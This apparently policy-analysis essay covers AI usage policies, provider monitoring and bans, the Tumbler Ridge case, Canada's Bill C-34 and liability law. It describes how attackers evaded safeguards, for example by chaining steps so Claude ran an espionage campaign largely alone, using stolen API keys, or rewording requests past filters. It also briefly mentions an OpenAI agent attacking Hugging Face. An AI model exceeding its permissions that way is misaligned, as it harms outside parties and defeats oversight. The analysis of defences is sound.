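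The restriction on surveillance rests partly on a political judgement. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right, but Congress can change the law, and voters can't remove Anthropic's management. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is another concern about reliability.

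Declining to sell something is very different from governing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* argues that Anthropic was entitled to choose its customers and the Pentagon was entitled to quietly find another supplier. The argument that Anthropic's refusal amounts to a veto would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, or if every provider imposed the same limits. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

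It is harder to say what the government may do beyond taking its business elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought a complete break with Anthropic was reasonable, because contractors had also built Claude into their work and checking every use would have been slow and uncertain. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the government's terms and being treated as a security threat. If the majority's reading stands, a provider that sells to the US military will have a strong reason to leave difficult restrictions out of its contract.

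### Where contracts run out

The Pentagon's copy of Claude shows how little a contract can do when the provider can't see what the customer is doing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the two restrictions "a purely contractual limit". If the Department had broken them, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. Publishers of open-weight models can't see what any of their users are doing, and they can't cut anyone off. A licence can still deter a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does almost nothing to stop an anonymous person who has downloaded the model.

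Contracts also leave out many of the people involved. A thief who steals a model's weights hasn't agreed to the usage policy, and neither have the job applicants and tenants whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect. These applicants and tenants probably can't demand the human review that the policy calls for, and they may not know which provider's policy applies, because Anthropic lets its customers withhold the model's name. A statute could give them the right to complain or sue.

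The provider can change the rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. The current policy's section on elections doesn't mention targeting. The update also limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. The current policy drops that limit and covers anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. In late 2025, an employer that used Claude to rank applicants internally could have argued that the requirements didn't apply to it, but it can't now.

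Both of these changes may have been improvements. Users had complained that the old political rules blocked policy research and civic education, and the wider high-risk rules protect more people. A provider can fix a bad rule far faster than a parliament can, but it can also drop a good one just as quickly, without approval from a regulator or court. Large customers can also bargain for exceptions, and the Pentagon won them for all but two restrictions.

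## Monitoring users and restricting access

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can check whether people follow its usage policy, because it processes every request. It can block a request, close an account, warn other companies or report a user to the police. To do any of this well, it has to identify a few dangerous users among a very large number of harmless ones.

### From an automatic flag to a closed account

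OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless, and tools that match files against known ones.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on or find that the user broke the rules.
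3. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the appeal itself.
4. If the case suggests serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk against set criteria.
5. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

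Narayanan and Kapoor point out that misuse is easier to recognise from a whole account than from a single request, but to review an account this way, staff have to read more of the user's private conversations.

Anthropic has a team that investigates suspected misuse of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team also follows up tips from partners and public sources. It tries to identify who is behind an account before closing it, then uses what it learned to improve detection. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate.

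*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic also blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as requests to build ransomware. A provider can block a request on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, because a mistaken block deprives an innocent user of one answer rather than the whole account.

### Why most alarms are false

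Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 are dangerous. In this invented example, a good automatic screen catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

A monitoring system that correctly flags 95 harmful conversations, but also flags 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless ones, raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

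In general, if a share p of conversations is dangerous, the screen catches a share s of those and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then:

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so false alarms far outnumber true ones even though the screen wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000.

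A second stage helps a great deal. Suppose human reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach them and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. Investigators then look more closely at the conversations the reviewers confirmed, recognising 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that is dangerous |
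|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the automatic screen | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After closer investigation | 77 | 5 | 94% |

Each stage also misses some of the dangerous conversations, 23 of the 100 in total. The reviews take a lot of staff time too. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 10,095 flagged conversations, the first review takes about 840 hours. A service with a billion conversations would need a hundred times as much.

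The table probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The harmless conversations that reach them are the ones the software flagged as dangerous, such as a crime novelist's research or a teenager's angry joke, and many will look dangerous to people too. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of these harmless conversations instead of 1%, they would confirm about 1,000 of them, and only 8% of all confirmed cases would be real.

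A company can't easily measure these error rates for violence, because it rarely learns whether a user it banned would have hurt anyone. Computer crime is easier to judge, because someone who uses an AI agent to break into a network commits much of the offence in the conversation, where an investigator can read it.

### What companies publish about misuse

That may be partly why Anthropic's most detailed figures concern hacking. Guru and colleagues, who work at the company, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity against a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and recorded 13,873 observations. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

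They then gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which product, and up to 30 for the actual or possible damage. The 54 accounts whose users had moved through networks averaged 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

The number of methods an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign of autumn 2025 had a risk score of 100, yet it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had connected the steps so that Claude could carry out much of the attack without them. A screen that only counted suspicious requests could have ranked it far too low.

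Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half. If Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk attackers both times, but 100 of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 250 in the second, the share would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues also saw more accounts being used to ask for help inside networks that attackers had already entered. This is some evidence of a real change, though better detection could affect that figure too.

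The study doesn't show how common misuse is, either. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for this reason, and Guru and colleagues chose them because the records were detailed enough to analyse. Attackers who asked for little, or hid their purpose well, would be less likely to be included.

Anthropic's case reports are even more selective. An August 2025 report (Anthropic, 2025) described, among other things, a shop for stolen payment cards and a chatbot for romance scams. It called the company's safeguards "generally effective", but a list of people the company caught can't establish that.

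Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it says "aren't typical misuse". In one, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Such cases are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, and they show other companies what to look for.

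Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, somebody used a model's output to train another model without permission. Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on Fable and Mythos. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or misused the stronger ones without anyone noticing.

Outsiders could judge a company's monitoring much better if they knew how many accounts it flagged, banned and restored on appeal, and how long it took to ban an account after its first misuse. A regulator could also run a blind test by planting staged conversations among the real ones and counting how many the company caught.

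### Access for verified users

Monitoring works badly when honest and malicious users make the same request. For example, a security engineer and an attacker might both ask a model to find the weak points in a network. In such cases, the provider can ask users to identify themselves.

Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic now routes riskier security work, which both attackers and defenders do, through its Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can keep using its models. Anthropic still blocks activity that no legitimate user should need, such as developing ransomware.

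Checking users could bring a large gain. Suppose 10,000 accounts want this sort of help, and 9,900 belong to defenders and 100 to attackers. Without a check, a developer can either serve everyone, including the 100 attackers, or refuse everyone, including the 9,900 defenders. A check that admitted 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers would serve 9,405 defenders and only five attackers.

It would also turn away 495 defenders, who would make up most of the 590 accounts refused, so a provider shouldn't treat a failed check as a sign of guilt. These defenders would probably include many freelancers, students and others without an employer to vouch for them, some of whom find flaws that large companies miss.

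The result of a user check depends on what evidence the provider asks for. A passport shows a person's name but not their job, and an employer's letter shows the job but not whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a security test. That permission separates a security test from a break-in. Testers need new permission for each assignment, so a single check at sign-up isn't enough.

A check at sign-up also does not establish who is using the account later. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole the keys that companies' software used to connect to AI models, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have confirmed that the key belonged to a genuine business. The provider would still have needed to notice the change in behaviour, and closing the account at once would have cut off the business as well as the criminals.

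### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother and then six people at the local school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, automated software detected the user's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it and banned her for breaking the usage policy. They also considered telling the police, but didn't because they found no "credible and imminent planning". The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic.

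According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity. Some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. At least on this account, the first stages of monitoring had worked, because software had flagged the activity and people had read it.

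The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes chat logs that a California court released in December against OpenAI's wishes. They show that by December 2024, about six months before the ban, she had told ChatGPT about wanting to carry out a shooting.

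O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that staff could refer a user who hadn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the June 2025 account. Global News asked exactly when the criteria changed, but OpenAI hadn't answered. If the change came before the shooting, rechecking old bans against the new criteria might have led OpenAI to call the police in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI would now recheck earlier cases, but that the company didn't specifically confirm this.

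A fair judgment of the decision in June 2025 requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming at the time, and what became of those users. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but the choice was much harder if there were 50,000 and hardly any of those users went on to hurt anyone. OpenAI can count these accounts, and a regulator could ask it to.

Nobody has established what the police would have done with a report either. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, claims that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons and whether public services failed, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press'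 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

### The rules that followed

The first changes were voluntary. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses. Its wording also became firmer. *Helping people when they need it most*, an earlier statement, said the company "may" refer imminent threats to the police, while its April 2026 statement says it does.

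In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill covering social media and chatbots. The text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would create a Digital Safety Commission and apply to chatbots with many users, or smaller ones that the government designates as a significant risk. Four of its provisions bear on a case like this:

- **Crisis intervention (section 51):** If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.
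- **Police notification (section 17):** The Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what it should pass on.
- **Disclosure (section 58):** The company must tell the Commission its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications it made.
- **No general search (section 12):** The bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

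The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's test of credible and imminent planning, and an account that divided OpenAI's reviewers might well have met it. But the bill doesn't require chatbot companies to notify the police. Had it been law in June 2025, a company could have disagreed with the guidelines and not notified the police, although it would later have had to report how many notifications it had made.

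The provisions on searching and on crises are also hard to reconcile. A chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something is checking for such statements. The bill seems to require companies to monitor conversations as they happen, but not to search stored ones.

None of this is law yet. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that on 5 December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

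### Should the law require a provider to warn the police?

The case for a duty to protect people is strongest when a company alone knows of a specific danger. The people at risk cannot protect themselves because they have not seen the conversation, and a phone call takes the company little effort. A well-known precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has extended this duty to an AI company.

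The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, whereas a chatbot company has text from hundreds of millions of people, some of them writing fiction. But a dozen OpenAI employees had looked into this account, so by then the company's position was somewhat closer to a therapist's.

In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The earlier example supports her. If police received every automatic alarm and each took an hour to check, they would spend more than 10,000 hours to find 95 dangerous conversations. A company that feared punishment for missing a dangerous conversation might also make its screen more sensitive. If the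 screen then caught 99% of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, police would get four more true reports and 90,000 more false ones.

This objection is much weaker against a duty that begins after human review. In the same example, reviewers would pass on 186 conversations, nearly half of them dangerous, and closer investigation would reduce that number to 82. A duty to report serious threats that trained staff have confirmed therefore looks practical, if reviewers are anywhere near as accurate as the example assumes.

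A duty to report what reviewers find would still give a company a reason to employ fewer reviewers, or to tell them to be slow to reach a conclusion. Lawmakers could deal with this by setting a minimum standard for monitoring, but companies would then have to read more private conversations.

In the newspaper column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues for making companies more open about their practices instead of expanding reporting to the police. The disclosure rules in Bill C-34 partly do this. A count of notifications to the police would be more useful if it included the results, because 500 reports that uncovered 200 real threats would justify a very different policy from 500 that uncovered two. The police would have to supply those results.

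Companies can also alert a user's family or another trusted person instead of the police. OpenAI may alert parents when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. In April 2026, it announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Relatives can often tell a joke from a plan better than strangers can, although some relatives are themselves in danger. In its earlier statement, OpenAI said that it didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy.

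### Privacy, mistaken bans and users who leave

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a colleague, and monitoring means a stranger may read them. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. But a company that keeps conversations for safety reasons may later have to give them to a court, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge logs.

Bill C-34 protects conversations with chatbots less than messages between friends. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents the exclusion of private messaging as a privacy protection. But in the bill's text, that exclusion covers social media and certain other online services, not chatbots. There is a reason to treat them differently, since the company's own product writes half of a chatbot conversation, but users may consider both equally private.

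Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that users may censor themselves and that private chats could reach the police. It interprets section 51 as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, which it says could include the RCMP. But the section only requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, not to send the conversation anywhere. The broader worry is still reasonable, because someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop talking about them, to a chatbot or anyone else, if they expect a visit from the police.

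A false report to the police can be dangerous. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find a user's location and how it would guard against "swatters", who could pose as someone else and make threats so that armed police raid that person's home. A company should therefore tell the police how sure it is of the user's identity, as well as what the user wrote.

Mistaken bans are a smaller harm but a far more common one. If OpenAI banned everyone the reviewers in the example had confirmed as dangerous, it would ban more harmless users than dangerous ones. Some of the harmless users would lose only a convenience, while others would lose their work or a product their customers rely on. An appeal to the same company is better than nothing, but it may fail if the second reviewer works from the same guidelines as the first. A law could require the company to give reasons for a ban, decide appeals within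 a fixed time and let an outside body hear serious cases. The reasons would sometimes have to be vague, because a detailed explanation would help attackers avoid detection.

Companies that warn each other about banned users could stop a fraudster from moving to another provider. But a mistaken ban could then shut an innocent person out of several services at once, with no obvious place to appeal. Companies could reduce this harm by sharing the evidence, such as the address of a server used in an attack, and letting each provider make its own decision.

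Strict screening also harms legitimate research. People who study extremism, weapons or malware write much as dangerous users do, so it will flag a large share of them. Verified access helps researchers who have institutional backing. For the rest, a temporary restriction with a quick human review would do less damage than a ban.

Bans also push some people towards services that nobody monitors, including open-weight models on their own computers. How much this matters depends on the person. A state-sponsored group will have a replacement within days, so the main benefits of banning it are the delay and what the provider learned by watching it. A troubled teenager may not have the equipment or patience to run a model at home, but can easily open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI then lost track of her for eight months. Before banning someone for threatening violence,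 a provider should at least decide whether anyone else needs to know.

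## Liability after harm

When safeguards fail and somebody gets hurt, the victim can sue. A court then decides who should pay, and the prospect of paying may make companies more careful beforehand. Unlike a regulator's fine, damages go to the victim.

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model on pharmacy records and sells pharmacies an assistant that drafts dosing instructions. One draft gives ten times the right dose. A busy pharmacist approves it without checking, and the patient ends up in hospital. She could sue the pharmacy, the software firm, the model's provider or all three, and each could blame a choice someone else made.

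### How courts trace an injury back to a model

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The pharmacy is the easiest to hold liable because checking doses is its job. The software firm was probably negligent too if it never tested the assistant's doses after fine-tuning. The provider is harder to hold liable because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. But if the provider knew that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, a court might find that it should have warned its customers.

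Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. A product can be defective because the maker built one copy badly, chose an unsafe design or left out a necessary warning. In much of the US, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The difference from negligence is often smaller in practice, because many American courts judge a design by whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost.

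Foreseeability matters to both kinds of claim. A company need only have foreseen the general kind of accident, not the harm to this particular patient. A company can easily foresee that busy pharmacists will sometimes trust a plausible draft.

The pharmacist's approval is an intervening cause, a later act that contributes to the harm. A foreseeable intervening cause usually doesn't end the earlier company's responsibility, so the approval probably wouldn't protect the software firm. A court may treat an extraordinary or deliberately harmful act as a "superseding" cause, which does end that responsibility. If the pharmacist had seen a correct dose and raised it to poison the patient, the software firm would very probably escape liability.

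The component-parts rule limits the liability of a company that supplies only part of a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the state's version of the rule. Under that version, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective.

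The provider would therefore risk liability if its original model already confused milligrams with micrograms, or if its engineers had helped to design a faulty assistant. If it only sold access to a sound model and the software firm's data introduced the error, the rule would probably protect it. Fine-tuning on the provider's own servers falls in between, because the provider ran the process but the customer chose the data. Putting the same questions to a stored copy of the base model, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would help a court decide such a case.

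### When one company's care makes another's unnecessary

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness. Under this test, a company should take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury at one pharmacy, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Having a pharmacist check every draft costs $1,000 a year and removes 80% of the expected harm. The provider could also add a filter that blocks doubtful dosing answers. The filter costs $4,000 a year, mostly because it also blocks useful answers, and it halves whatever expected harm remains.

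| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Provider's filter only | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Pharmacy's check only | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The filter costs $4,000 and prevents $5,000 of harm on its own, so the provider would be careless to leave it out. Once the pharmacy checks the drafts, the filter prevents only $1,000 of harm, and leaving it out is reasonable. The pharmacy's check is worth its cost with or without the filter.

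The provider usually has to decide whether to add the filter without knowing which pharmacies will check their drafts. If a share q of pharmacies check, the filter prevents an average of $5,000 − $4,000q of harm at each. That covers the filter's cost only if no more than a quarter of them check. A court would therefore need evidence of how often pharmacies in general check their drafts, as well as whether this one did.

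The answer also depends on how the cost grows with the number of customers. If the provider could build a filter once for $4,000 and supply it to 100 pharmacies without blocking useful answers, the filter would prevent $100,000 of harm even if every pharmacy checked.

A pharmacy that can't pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. If it has only $50,000 to lose and no insurance, its expected loss is $500 a year without the check and $100 with it. The check would save it $400 but cost $1,000, so it would skip the check. It would need at least $125,000 to lose for the check to be worth its cost. If such pharmacies are common, the filter becomes worthwhile again, and liability gives the provider a reason to add it.

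A filter may be the only precaution against a malicious user, since somebody who wants to poison a relative can ask the model directly and no pharmacist will check the answer. But a determined user can keep rewording the request. If the filter removed only 10% of a $10,000 expected harm, it would fail Hand's test if it cost more than the $1,000 it prevented. So a provider sued over a crime will want to show that its safeguards were good, or that better ones wouldn't have stopped the user.

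### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from the design defects Garcia alleged, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms. A claim that a chatbot expressed a harmful idea might have failed, because courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. The ruling suggests that the pharmacy's patient could complain that the assistant let a dose through without a range check,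 not just that it wrote a false sentence.

The companies argued that they had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on the company's control over the app. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it may owe a duty to reduce it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

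Google's position matters most to companies that build general-purpose models. Conway held that Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But she let Garcia's component-parts claim continue because Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google and that the app couldn't have run without Google's computing services. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making any part of the app.

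The ruling is a weak precedent against ordinary providers. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Google's relationship with Character.AI was unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Character.AI began inside Google, left, and partly returned when Google licensed its technology and hired its key engineers. A provider that sells access to thousands of firms on standard terms is much less involved in each firm's product.

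At that stage, Conway also wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict on any of these questions.

### Misuse as a defence

OpenAI has used misuse as a defense more directly in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI listed possible causes including "unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to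 act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

The defences on OpenAI's list differ greatly in strength. A company has a good defence if it couldn't have foreseen a use. Its defence is weaker if the use only broke its rules, because a rule against something suggests that the company expected people to try it. A long usage policy could therefore help a victim prove that a use was foreseeable. Breaking the rules may still count against the user. In California, a jury can reduce an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault, so a user with a $1 million claim who was 20% at fault would get $800,000.

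The misuse defence is stronger when a user deliberately hurts somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also raised a free speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the attack disputes that defence.

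A company's argument that it couldn't have known is weaker if its staff had already read the conversations, as OpenAI's had in the Tumbler Ridge case. This gives companies an incentive to monitor users less, because they may then find it easier to plead ignorance. Courts could counter that incentive by asking what a company with reasonable monitoring would have known.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

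A claim that OpenAI's advertising misled parents about ChatGPT's safety partly avoids the misuse defence, because the parents would have been misled before any child typed a request. The states also complain that some safeguards are easy to get round, which implies that OpenAI should have planned for evasion. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

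These suits are at an early stage. Many private suits are in a coordinated proceeding in California, and more were filed in the same week as the states' suits. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the plaintiffs.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

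The pharmacy example would work out roughly like this:

| Company | When it is liable | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model was defective and made the assistant defective | The fault lay in the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions |
| Software firm | The assistant was defective, even if the fault lay in the model | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
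| Another firm that substantially modifies the assistant without the manufacturer's consent, then supplies it | The modified assistant was defective | The fault lay in a part that it didn't change |
| Non-commercial publisher of an open-source model | Not liable under the directive | None needed |
| Pharmacy that only uses the assistant | Not liable under the directive | None needed, though national negligence law still applies |

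If the provider and the software firm are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the software firm built on a non-commercial open-source model, only the firm is liable for the model's defects.

Under the older approach, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after it supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence for software that stays within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A provider that runs a model on its own servers and updates it every few months will seldom be able to use the defence. Control also includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises, so a provider that sells a fine-tuning service may keep some responsibility for the results, although a court would have to decide how much.

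The directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children or of people who lose concentration. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the damages. If a third party contributed, for example by exploiting a security flaw, the manufacturer still owes the full amount.

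The victim of a criminal who used AI must still show that the product was defective. The preamble ties foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A provider could argue that people aren't entitled to expect a model to withstand a determined criminal, and no court has settled the point.

**Proof.** The patient must normally prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

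Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. It largely excludes property and data used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own, so an applicant whom a hiring tool rejected because of her age would have to use other laws.

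In an example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't change that.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

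### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Because it covered fault rather than defective products, it could have helped the rejected job applicant. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

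In October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and it doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

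Van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development too. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members worry that people and businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent shows the gap. Hugging Face cannot claim under the product directive because it is a company. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary national law, but without the directive's help with proof.

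### California and Congress

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The software firm couldn't blame the assistant for inventing a dose by itself, but it could still argue that the error didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the pharmacist was at fault. The law doesn't decide which of the companies should pay.

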